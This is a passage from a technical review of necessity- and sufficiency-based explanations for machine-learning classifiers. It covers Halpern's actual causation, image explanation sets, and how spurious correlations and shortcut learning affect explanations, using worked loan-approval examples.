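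DiCE generates varied counterfactual examples, and Watson and colleagues compared it with LENS on 50 people from the Adult income data. For the large majority of them, LENS found changes that moved the entries a shorter total distance. For a 42-year-old government employee, DiCE proposed five sets of changes, each to between two and six entries, with distances from 3.2 to 11.6. LENS found that changing only his education or only his marital status would be enough, with a distance of 1 each. Its other three suggestions had greater distances than any of DiCE's because they could not include education or marital status. Every feature could vary independently in the test, so none of these suggestions should be taken as advice.

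### Adding a causal model

Watson and colleagues agree that causal relations among a person's features matter when the goal is to advise that person. They ran LENS twice for a 23-year-old man whom a credit classifier had turned down, first treating his features as independent and then using a causal model. They drew the model's causal graph themselves and fitted its equations to the German credit data.

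| Features independent | Cost | With the causal model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled job | 1 | Age 24 | 0.07 |
| No checking account recorded | 1 | Sex female | 1 |
| Loan of 30 months instead of 45 | 1.25 | Highly skilled job | 1 |
| Age 34 and no savings recorded | 1.84 | Rented housing | 1 |
| Age 65 and owning a home | 4.23 | No savings recorded | 1 |

Only the job appears in both lists. With the causal model, LENS favours features near the start of the graph, such as age, because changing them also changes the features they affect. But Watson and colleagues set the threshold to 0, so an action could be listed even if it had little chance of working, and the man can't act on some of the new advice. The example shows that a causal model can change the advice, but not that the new advice is good.

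### What the course's score means

In the loan example, half of all applicants took the course, the bank approves half, and 34 per cent both took the course and got the loan. The course's sufficiency and necessity are therefore both 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, although the program never reads whether an applicant took it. The scores are the same in both stories, but the course helps people only in story B.

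Irrelevant factors can get high sufficiency and necessity scores in LENS. When a reviewer worried that LENS might accept factors that make no sense as explanations, Watson and colleagues replied that such factors should get low scores and so cause no serious problems in practice. But if a bank approved half its applicants and each applicant tossed a coin, heads would have a sufficiency and a necessity of 0.5. At a bank that approves 90 per cent of applicants, owning a pair of shoes would have a sufficiency of about 0.9 and a necessity of about 1. We therefore have to compare a sufficiency score with how common the outcome is, and a necessity score with how common the factor is.

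Watson and colleagues could also reply that past records are the wrong context for a causal question. Their framework allows others, and the course's scores depend on the choice:

| Context | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's records | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A coin toss sets the course entry in each file | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A coin toss decides who takes the course, story A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
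| A coin toss decides who takes the course, story B | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The second row correctly shows that the program ignores the course, since an irrelevant factor scores 0.5. The last two rows show whether the course helps people, but we can't determine from the records which of the two applies. The framework can express a causal question, but the user has to supply the causal knowledge needed to answer it.

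This helps to settle a dispute with Galhotra and colleagues, the researchers behind LEWIS, who wrote that existing methods can produce "incorrect and misleading explanations" because they focus on correlation. Watson and colleagues read this as applying to all non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency, and replied that it was a normative judgement inconsistent with many common uses of the terms. The original remark concerned only methods that score the influence of inputs or imitate the program with a simpler one. Galhotra and colleagues accept that some logical definitions correspond to a LEWIS score of 1, though they object that the logical methods ignore causal links among the features and can't handle programs that involve chance.

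The logical reading gives the same answer as querying the program in the loan example, where high savings are both necessary and sufficient and the course is neither. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) develops such a reading, in which a sufficient reason is a set of feature values that leads directly to a different decision. Probabilities from the bank's records can also help someone predict who will get a loan, or show an auditor that most approvals go to one group. LENS allows factors that the program never reads, such as race, partly for this purpose. If membership of a racial group scored 0.68 against a baseline of 0.5, the auditor would have a reason to investigate before knowing the cause.

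Galhotra and colleagues are right about explanations that people will take as reasons or advice. If the bank told a rejected applicant that the course was 68 per cent sufficient for approval, she would probably take it, and in story A she would be wasting her time. The figure would be just as misleading for an approved applicant who wanted to know whether the course had got her the loan.

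## The view that an explanation must find the causal path that was active

Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks a man's credit before deciding on his loan and rejects every woman without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without looking at it, so her gender seems to be the reason. But a man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one. Changing only Alice's gender or only her credit would not change the decision, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0 for both.

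They then add some exceptions. The bank checks 20 per cent of women and skips the check for 10 per cent of men, and it still rejects anyone it doesn't check. It approves 5 per cent of the men who fail the check and rejects 10 per cent of the women who pass it. PN is now above 0 for both facts:

- Gender: as a man, Alice would have had a 90 per cent chance of a check and, after failing it, a 5 per cent chance of approval. This gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
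- Credit: as a woman with good credit, she would have had a 20 per cent chance of a check and, after passing it, a 90 per cent chance of approval. This gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

PN therefore ranks her credit well above her gender, and both figures come entirely from the exceptions.

Part of the trouble is that the calculation covers all women with bad credit, including the fifth whose credit the bank checked, even though we know the bank did not check this woman's. Better credit would therefore have changed nothing for her, so the PN of her credit is 0. The PN of her gender is about 0.044, because the bank would have checked seven in eight such women had they been men, and 0.875 × 0.05 = 0.044. Gender now scores higher than credit, but 0.044 is a tiny score for the fact that kept her from being considered at all. The score is low because the bank would nearly always have rejected a man with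 her credit too.

PN measures what a change would have achieved. Research on actual causation is about which of several possible causes produced the outcome in a particular case. On this view, an explanation has to find the path from cause to outcome that was active.

### Halpern's definition of a cause

The standard example, which philosophers call a case of preemption, is a variant of the one with Suzy and Billy. Both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw was not necessary, even though she plainly broke the bottle and he did not.

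Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, has proposed a definition that handles such cases. As Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, state it, a fact or set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the facts, while holding some other facts at their actual values, would have changed the outcome. If the analyst holds nothing fixed, this is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have differed.
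3. Nothing in the set is superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Taking away Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

Alice's case works the same way at the strict bank, which makes no exceptions. The model of the bank includes a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice did not fail one, because she never had one. If we hold that fixed and make her a man, the bank approves her, so her gender is a cause. Changing only her credit never gets her approved, so her credit is not a cause. Changing both facts would also get her approved, but the pair fails the third condition because changing her gender is enough by itself.

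The result identifies the rule that rejected Alice, which is useful to an auditor looking for discrimination. It doesn't show that a man with her record would have got the loan. The test involves a hypothetical man with bad credit who has not failed a check, and the strict bank has no such applicants. The result would also be bad advice for an applicant, because Alice would have got the loan only if both facts had been different.

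Querying the program can't establish an actual cause either. Suppose another bank checks everybody's credit, rejects those who fail and then rejects any women who are left. Both banks approve only men with good credit, so they make the same decision about every applicant. But at the second bank, Alice's credit caused her rejection, because the bank turned her down before it considered her gender. To tell the banks apart, we have to know the steps each takes between input and decision.

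### From causes to explanations

Halpern defines an explanation relative to the situations that the person asking considers possible. A set of facts explains an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- Sufficiency: in every one of those situations, setting the facts would produce the outcome.
- Necessity: whenever the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts is an actual cause or part of one.
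- Minimality: no smaller set of facts meets the two conditions above.
- Possibility: the facts and the outcome both hold in at least one of the situations.

Few explanations meet the first two conditions without exception, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, which have two scores. The first, α, is the share of cases that meet the necessity condition, among those where the facts and the outcome both hold. The second, β, is the share of all cases in which setting the facts would produce the outcome.

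We can calculate both scores for an approval in the loan example, assuming that neither the course nor a job ever does harm:

| Fact | α, story A | β, story A | α, story B | β, story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High savings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady job | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Course | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The job's α is 0.75 because three quarters of the people with both a job and high savings would not have high savings without the job. The course's α in story B is 0.53, the same as its PN. Only one path leads from the course to approval. Holding a fact on that path fixed would block it, so Halpern's second condition reduces to the ordinary test. His definition can differ from PN only if a second path could have produced the same outcome.

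The β score covers everyone, including people who would get the loan anyway, whereas the probability of sufficiency (PS) covers only people who lack both the cause and the outcome. The course therefore has a β of 0.50 in story A even though it has no effect there, so a high β means little unless α is also high.

### What changes for image classifiers

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues based their necessity and sufficiency scores on Halpern's definition of explanation, but Chockler and Halpern find that the adapted definition is stricter than the original. The adapted definition requires an explanation to contain a complete actual cause, whereas Halpern's requires only that one fact in the explanation be part of an actual cause, which may also include facts outside the explanation.

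A small election shows the difference. Three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and she needs one vote to win. The first and third vote for her. Neither vote alone is an actual cause of her win, because the other would still have elected her, but the two votes together are a cause. Under Halpern's definition, the first person's vote explains the win, since it guarantees victory and is part of a cause. Under the stricter definition, the only explanation is that all three voted for her, because in some situations all three do, and then only the three votes together are a cause.

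Classifying pictures is often like this election. A classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each of these counts as an explanation under Halpern's definition, but only all of them together count under the stricter one. Chockler and Halpern prove that anything meeting the stricter conditions is also a partial explanation in Halpern's sense, so the stricter definition produces acceptable explanations but rules out many shorter ones. The shorter ones can leave out other parts of the picture that the classifier also responded to, as with the brain scans of Bharti and colleagues.

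Halpern's definition also covers absences, as when a classifier reports no tumour. The explanation is then a set of pixels whose values make "no tumour" very likely and would have to change, perhaps along with those of other pixels, for the classifier to report a tumour.

Because tumours are rare, however, the value of a single pixel can score highly on both α and β as an explanation of "no tumour", even though one pixel is no reason to believe that a whole brain is healthy. This would happen with a pixel that helps to explain the label "tumour" in some other scan but has a different value in this one. Its value here would score highly because almost every scan is free of tumours and because changing that pixel and a few others would typically make a tumour appear.

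Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but would instead calculate the probabilities from patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and require α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites. An analyst could also consider only the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist does when explaining a clear scan to a colleague. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can be, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would be enough. Chockler and Halpern didn't test these ideas on a classifier. They report that no existing tool for image classifiers could explain an absence, because the tools rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the top of the list. A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious ranking.

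For images, the part of the definition that finds the active path is usually redundant. Chockler and Halpern prove that if the features don't affect one another and the program could have given another answer, any minimal set that meets the sufficiency condition also meets the necessity condition. Researchers nearly always assume that pixels don't affect one another. Chockler and Halpern give an invented exception, in which switching on one pixel switches off another, and say that no current method accounts for such links.

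### Sufficient, necessary and complete parts of a picture

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn these ideas into a program that treats every pixel as either visible or masked. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier gives the original label when only those pixels are visible, and necessary if masking them changes the label. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, and a 1-complete set also reproduces the classifier's original confidence in the label.

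Finding exact sets is too slow for real images. Kelly and Chockler prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as the images grow. Their program therefore approximates the sets, using an existing tool, ReX, to rank the pixels by how much it estimates each one contributes to the label. The program then adds pixels to a blank image in that order and masks the same pixels in the original, until the classifier gives the filled-in image the original label and the masked image a different one.

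They tested three classifiers (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) on three standard collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. The program took about 6 seconds per image for the first two classifiers and 16 seconds for Swin_t. On average, a sufficient set covered about 4 per cent of the image, but a 1-complete set covered about 53 per cent. They also tried rankings from two other explanation tools, LIME and Grad-CAM. Sufficient sets averaged 14 per cent of the image with LIME. With Grad-CAM, they averaged about 5 per cent for ResNet50 and 61 per cent for Swin_t. The 1-complete sets were about the same size with all three tools, at 53 to 59 per cent.

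The gap between 4 and 53 per cent shows how little a sufficient set may tell us. ResNet50 recognised a washbasin in one photograph with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny part of the picture was sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of 0.04. The complete set gave a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole picture did, and when that set was masked, the classifier reported a toilet seat. It took 82 per cent of the image to restore the original confidence of 0.6.

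A sufficient set can also stop being sufficient when more of the input is revealed. In a photograph of a ladybird, a few pixels were enough to produce the right label, but adding a handful of others from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must keep the label under many different maskings.

Their model assumes that pixels don't affect one another, so the explanations come from querying the program with masked images. The experiments set masked pixels to 0, which produces pictures unlike any photograph, a weakness shared by other methods that use such queries.

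### Averaging over the facts held fixed

To apply Halpern's definition, an analyst has to find one set of held facts that reveals the cause, and may have to try every set. Urbaniak and colleagues replace this search with an average that they call probabilistic causal impact. Given a causal model fitted to data, it works as follows:

1. Draw the background factors at random.
2. Draw a set of facts to change, which must include the feature being scored, and a set of other facts to hold at their actual values.
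3. Run the model twice with these draws, once with the first set of facts at their actual values and once with altered values.
4. Record a success if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not.

The score is the share of successes, scaled down by how often the draws include the feature. For outcomes on a scale, the analyst can measure how far each run's outcome is from the actual one.

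For Alice, the analyst may change gender, credit or both, and may or may not hold fixed whether she failed a check. In the most likely situation, which has a probability of 0.7, the bank did not check her but would have if she were a man. Changing only her gender then gives her a 5 per cent chance of approval if nothing is held fixed, because she would fail the check and the bank approves only 5 per cent of the men who fail. Approval is certain if the analyst also holds fixed that she did not fail a check, or changes both her gender and her credit. Over all situations, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the analyst never holds the check fixed, the order reverses, with 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit.

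Unlike a search for a single revealing set, averaging can take account of how likely the causal path was. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. Someone else drops one 200 feet away, which sets a squirrel's tail alight, and the squirrel runs to the pump. Both acts are actual causes of a fire, but the second person seems less responsible. An analyst can give less weight to unlikely circumstances like the squirrel, which lowers the second act's score.

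The average also depends on choices with no obvious right answer. Alice's credit gets a score three quarters as high as her gender's, although the bank probably never looked at her credit. About 90 per cent of that score comes from runs that also change her gender. If we changed only one fact at a time, her gender would score about four times as high as her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with different limits on how many facts change together, and trusting a ranking more if it stays the same.

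Under certain conditions, the method provably agrees with Halpern's definition. For a given setting of the background factors, a set of facts has a positive score exactly when it meets the first two conditions of that definition. The actual causes are exactly the sets with a positive score that contain no smaller set with a positive score.

They also tested the method on an artificial model that contained ordinary causes, duplicate causes, preempted causes and an irrelevant variable. The method passed all ten checks, for instance by giving a higher score to the cause that acted than to the one it preempted. Since they designed both the model and the checks, this shows that the method does what they intended, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would do on an unfamiliar problem.

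In the scaling tests, each method had 60 minutes per problem size. The exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables. Sampling, using only the necessity half of the score, continued to between 73 and 145 variables, and it identified the right causes more than 85 per cent of the time up to at least 60 variables. These problems suited sampling because whenever a small set of held facts revealed a cause, so did any larger set containing it. If only one rare set reveals the cause, sampling may miss it, and finding it can take as long as the full search. The method also ran on a property-valuation model in commercial use, but nobody knows the right answers for that model, so the test shows only that the method can handle a model of that size.

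### The price of finding the path

An exact search takes a lot of computation because each variable can be changed, held fixed or left free. With 17 variables there are 3¹⁷ combinations, or about 129 million, and with 20 there are about 3.5 billion. A PN calculation for one feature compares only two values of that feature.

The answer can also depend on how the analyst describes the case. The model of Alice's strict bank had a variable for failing a check. We could instead use a variable for whether a check took place, and say that the bank approves anyone who has had a check and has good credit. Every applicant gets the same decision as before. But holding the missing check fixed now keeps Alice rejected whatever her gender, and if we let it vary, she is checked as a man and fails. Her gender is no longer a cause on its own, but only together with her credit, which the bank never looked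 at. PN is at least consistent, since it is 0 for each fact under both descriptions.

A defender of Halpern's definition could reply that the second model is poor because it omits a step that actually happens, the result of the check. That seems right for this bank, whose procedure we know. The reply is harder to apply to a person's life, where nobody has a list of the steps. The analyst decides whether to include "did not lose the job" as a variable separate from "has a job", and that choice may change the answer.

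Finding the active path also requires more causal knowledge than PN does. Records and experiments can bound PN without any equations. Halpern's test requires the equations for every step between cause and outcome, and knowledge of what happened at each step in the particular case. Probabilistic causal impact requires a complete fitted model. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well, so they average the score over the models that are plausible given the data. In the loan example, this average would mix story A, where the course has no effect, with story B, where it does, in proportions that can't be determined from the table of applicants.

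The requirement is easier to meet when the path lies inside a program with readable steps. For example, Alice's bank could log whether it ran a credit check. But a neural network has no step labelled "credit check", and there is no log of causal paths that run through events in people's lives.

### Paths to rare events

For rare events, part of this cost may be avoidable. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, study explanations that trace an unusual outcome back through a chain of events, and their scores need only the probabilities of outcomes under interventions. They build on an existing explanation score:

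E = 1 − log P(y | do(x)) / log P(y)

The score is 0 if the cause x leaves the probability of the outcome y unchanged, and 1 if it makes the outcome certain. A path's score uses the probability that every event on the path happens once the analyst sets the root causes, instead of P(y | do(x)). In story B of the loan example, the course raises the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.68, so its score is 0.44. The path through a job and savings has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a score of 0.36. The path's score is lower because some people who take the course get the loan without finding a job.

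The path score can reveal a poorly explained step in a story. Haghighat and Janzing had a language model invent a story to explain a man's homelessness, in which he developed schizophrenia, lost three jobs, was evicted, had no family to help him and became homeless. In separate conversations, the same model estimated the probabilities of the four steps as 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the probability of long-term homelessness as 0.0005. The score was only 0.29, mainly because eviction does little to explain why he had no family support. His illness would explain this better, which suggests adding an arrow from illness to lack of family support. Haghighat and Janzing point out that a high score would not prove the story true, since the causal graph or the probabilities could be wrong.

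They also connect the score to PN. Without confounding, the formula for PN under monotonicity is 1 − P(y|x') / P(y|x). If the cause makes the outcome more likely, P(y|x') is no higher than the overall probability P(y), so

PN ≥ 1 − P(y) / P(y|x) = 1 − P(y)^E

Suppose an outcome happens about once in 148 cases and the explanation score is only 0.2. The cause then raises the probability of the outcome from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent, and PN is at least 0.63. Haghighat and Janzing state the result for monotonic causes, but the bound also holds without monotonicity, because the formula they start from still gives a lower bound on PN. The bound does require that there is no confounding.

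The bound is weak for common outcomes. For the course in story B, it gives 1 − 0.5/0.68 = 0.26, about half the value of 0.53 under monotonicity. PS can be low even when PN is high. If a cause raises the probability of an outcome from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, PN is almost 1, but PS is only about 0.01. Haghighat and Janzing think a low PS matters little for explaining something that has already happened.

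PN works well here because a rare outcome seldom has two sufficient causes at once, so preemption is unlikely. This holds on average, but a particular case can be an exception. If a man has been both poisoned and stabbed, and either would have killed him, PN given both facts is 0 for each, and only the order of events can show which one killed him.

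## What confounding and spurious correlation in training data do to explanations

The scores described so far concern a classifier's decisions. A lender also wants those decisions to be right, which depends on what causes the label, here whether the borrower repays. Confounding in the training data can cause two problems. The training algorithm may build the classifier around a feature that doesn't cause the label, and a high score for that feature can then be accurate even though the classifier is bad. An analyst may also estimate the score from records in which the feature and the decision share a cause, which makes the score wrong even if the classifier is good.

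### A second lender

Suppose people repay their loans exactly when they have high savings. The bank in the loan example approves exactly those people, so it never makes a mistake. A second lender's files record only whether each applicant took the training course. In its training data, 68 per cent of people who took the course repaid, and 32 per cent of those who didn't take it repaid. The most accurate program it can train on these files approves everyone who took the course and is right 68 per cent of the time.

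For this lender's approvals, the course is fully necessary and sufficient, so PN, PS and PNS are all 1. In both stories, an analyst would get the same figures by querying the program or using the records. The next table compares the two lenders, assuming the course never prevents anyone from having high savings.

| PN of the course | Bank, story A | Bank, story B | Second lender, story A | Second lender, story B |
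|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval, true value | 0 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| For approval, estimated from records without adjustment | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| For repayment, true value | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

In story A, the bank's classifier is good but the analyst's score is wrong, and she can correct it by comparing applicants with the same job status. The analyst's score for the second lender is already correct, so adjusting it would not help. The classifier itself is bad, and the lender needs a different one.

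The difference matters once people act on the explanation. If everyone takes the course, the second lender approves 100 per cent of applicants. In story A, repayment stays at 50 per cent, so the program is right only half the time. In story B, repayment rises to 68 per cent. A rejected applicant who takes the course in story A gets her loan, but her chance of repaying it is still 32 per cent.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) calls this outcome acceptance without improvement. A lender that guarantees approval to people who make such changes commits itself to misclassifying them, so the paper proposes that lenders recommend only actions that improve the outcome they want to predict. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) finds that applicants who follow standard recourse advice may still be rejected because their own actions affect the lender's decisions,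 whereas improvement-focused advice still leads to approval in a broad range of settings. In story A, once everyone has taken the course, only half of them repay, so a lender that retrained its program on the new data would have no reason to count the course.

### Classifiers that learned the wrong feature

The best-known cases come from medicine. In the 1990s, a program trained on hospital records learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept many of them alive. Another program, reported in 2018, looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It relied on marks that differed between hospitals, which helped predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,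 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2021 about programs for detecting COVID-19, and describes the phenomenon as established but its mechanism inside the network as unexplained.

Researchers call such features shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists others, including surgeons' ink in photographs of skin, chest drains in X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner. Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) interprets shortcuts as correlations induced by confounders. This fits the hospital marks but fits chest drains less well, because doctors insert a drain to treat a condition they have already found. The drain is an effect of the condition, and removing it from the image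 would not make the patient healthy.

More recent programs have the same fault. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely alone. They took scans with no reported disease, made six copies of each, added a different disease to each copy, and ran four existing diagnostic programs on them. The test therefore resembles a measurement of the probability of sufficiency. Adding one disease changed the programs' scores for all the others; for example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs were especially affected, rising by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+ was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles.

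A radiologist and a trainee judged 93 per cent of 800 edited scans realistic, although they had no real scans for comparison. More seriously, the editor often added more than was requested. For most other diseases, 35 to 50 per cent of the edited scans also showed an enlarged heart, as did 92 per cent of those edited to show fluid in the lungs. A program that reported an enlarged heart in these scans was therefore often right. These unrequested changes can't easily explain the changes in the hernia scores, but they mean that the test overstates some of the shortcuts.

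In text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate a correlation in the data from its use by the classifier. One of their tasks is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" goes with contradiction, which alone doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. They therefore proceed in three steps:

1. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text has the pattern.
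2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep the patterns that go with a particular label.
3. Another language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls.

Ten patterns passed the second step. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern was strongly linked to its label, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither classifier used it. So a spurious correlation in the training data is a reason to test whether a classifier relies on it, but doesn't show that it does.

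On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test had an effect. They expected this, because words such as "awful" express the sentiment that the classifier has to detect. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they may have replaced one such word with another. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores these words. The edits also change other things about a text and often remove several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

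*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six larger models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case history with a medical image, and then removed the image. GPT-5's score fell from 80.89 to 67.56 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but scores stayed relatively stable on questions from another journal. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images. A high score without the image is also weak evidence of a spurious correlation, because the case history can contain good reasons for a diagnosis.

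### Whether explanations expose the fault

Ordinary testing often misses a shortcut because developers usually test the classifier on a held-out part of their data, which contains the same correlation as the rest. Delzer and Bender point out that accuracy therefore stays high until somebody uses the classifier elsewhere. Many researchers hope that explanations will expose the problem sooner.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial signals in training data so that they knew which models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: scores for input features, scores for human concepts, and rankings of the training examples that influenced a decision. None was effective when the user didn't know what signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as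 a blurred background. Feature scores also raised false alarms about models that did not use the signal. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. But these experiments compare models that learned a planted signal with models that did not, and a hospital usually can't make that comparison because it has only one model.

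*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests explanations for false alarms. It first makes sure that the models have learned the intended relationship, then adds a bright pixel to test images with a particular label and measures how much the explanations change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as still a significant challenge. It reports that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on unfamiliar data.

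Delzer and Bender tested whether explanations help repair image classifiers trained on very few examples without the shortcut. Several repair methods require each image to be labeled for whether it contains the shortcut. People can rarely supply these labels, so Delzer and Bender also used SpRAy, a tool that groups images by the regions the classifier relied on. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups. Even so, repair methods that use explanations generally worked better than the others. The most consistent method adds counterfactual versions of the training images, in which the shortcut no longer goes with the class label, to the training data.

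Even a perfect explanation of a classifier's decision doesn't show whether the feature it identifies causes the outcome. For the second lender, every correct method would identify the course as the reason for approval in both stories. Somebody then has to judge whether the course causes repayment. Such a judgment is easy for a hospital's mark on an X-ray, which clearly doesn't cause pneumonia, but hard for a training course, which might well improve a person's finances.

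### Training classifiers on necessary and sufficient features

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) proposes using PNS during training to prevent the fault. In one example, a classifier labels photographs of dogs. Adding a dog's face to a photograph without one would change the correct label, but adding grass would not, even if most dogs in the training data stand on grass. The paper therefore defines a feature as non-spurious if its PS for the label is high, and as efficient if its PN is high. Its method, CAUSAL-REP, looks for features with a high PNS, using the lower bound given earlier, P(y | do(feature present)) − P(y | do(feature absent)).

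Since the training data contain no interventions, the method has to estimate both terms from the photographs and labels. Wang and Jordan assume that the label depends only on the photograph, because an annotator wrote down what she saw in it. Anything that affects the photograph can then affect the label only through the photograph. They allow for a hidden common cause of the pixels, such as the design of the scene, and estimate it by fitting a statistical model to the photographs. The method then compares photographs with and without a feature while holding this estimate and the other learned features fixed. If a dog's face already accounts for the label, grass adds nothing and gets a score near zero.

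They tested this on pictures of the digits 3 and 8, where colour went with the digit in training. When the correlation was above 0.5, CAUSAL-REP classified new pictures more accurately than standard methods and stayed close to the best accuracy possible. But the method can't work if the correlation is perfect. If all the dogs stood on grass and no other animals did, the data would not be enough to separate the effects of the face and the grass, and CAUSAL-REP would use neither.

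The assumption about annotators is reasonable for holiday photographs. It is doubtful for X-rays if the doctor who wrote the report knew the patient's symptoms, and it fails for loans, because no annotator decides who repays. If the second lender used the formula with its own files, the course would get 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 in both stories, so training would reward the program for using it, although its true PNS for repayment in story A is 0. The course would get 0 if the files also recorded savings, because it adds nothing once savings are known, or if they held enough information to reconstruct who had a steady job. The objective therefore removes a spurious feature when the real cause or the common cause can be recovered from the data, and otherwise rewards it.

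In *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) want classifiers that still work when the data change. A common approach is to look for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across those changes, but they argue that such a feature may still be a poor guide. In their example, having feet is sufficient to identify a cat but not necessary, because a picture may not show the cat's feet. Pointed ears are necessary for a cat, but foxes have them too.

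Their method, CaSN, learns a representation of each case, meaning a short list of numbers that summarises it, together with an altered version of the representation. The quantity to minimise, which they call PNS risk, is

(how often the classifier is wrong with the real version) + (how often it is right with the altered version)

The first term is low if the representation is sufficient for the right answer, and the second is low if it is necessary. In training, CaSN minimises twice the first term plus the rate at which the two versions lead to the same answer, which is an upper bound on the sum of the two terms. It also searches for the altered version that makes the risk highest, but keeps that version at least a minimum distance from the real one, since a tiny change shouldn't alter the meaning of a picture.

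This risk corresponds to PNS only under exogeneity and monotonicity. The measure of agreement between the two versions is meant to enforce monotonicity. For exogeneity, Yang and colleagues offer three variants of the method, each for a different causal graph. Two of them also require each case to be labelled with its source, such as the hospital or the style of picture, and penalise representations that behave differently across sources. Comparing sources is also one way to find causal structure, which a later section covers.

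In a single-source simulation by Yang and colleagues, CaSN's representation still followed the necessary and sufficient cause when the spurious correlation was strong, but it also picked up more of the spurious feature. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the representation followed each feature, the score for the cause was 0.90 with a weak spurious correlation and 0.91 with a strong one, while the score for the spurious feature rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

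The gains on photographs were small. On PACS, a collection of images in four styles, including photographs and sketches, the basic version averaged 86.0 per cent accuracy on an unseen style, against 85.5 for ordinary training. On the hardest style, the best version scored 81.4 per cent against 79.3. On a second collection, an older method had the best average, 78.6 per cent against 78.2.

An unseen common cause would cause the same error in CaSN as in CAUSAL-REP. If the data came from one source and didn't record jobs or savings, the course in story A would look like a necessary and sufficient cause of repayment. A second source would help only if the link between course and repayment were different there, which it wouldn't be if every town had the same mix of jobs and courses.

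### Scoring the prediction in place of the label

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies PNS to text classifiers that give a few words from the text as the explanation for each decision. A selector picks out the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In beer reviews, comments on smell and taste tend to agree, so a selector trained only for accuracy may pick the comments on taste to explain a rating for smell.

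For each selected word, the method drops the word, keeps the other selected words and measures how far the predicted probability of the correct label falls. This fall, or zero if there is none, is a lower bound on the word's PNS, and training rewards a high bound. Using a lower bound avoids assuming monotonicity, but the method still assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the selection and the label, which the paper paraphrases as "our text already contains all information". This may be true of a review, but it is less likely to be true of the medical claims the paper also analyses. For example, a patient's general frailty might cause the illness and also lead a doctor to order a test. If the claims don't mention frailty, the test would look like a cause of the illness.

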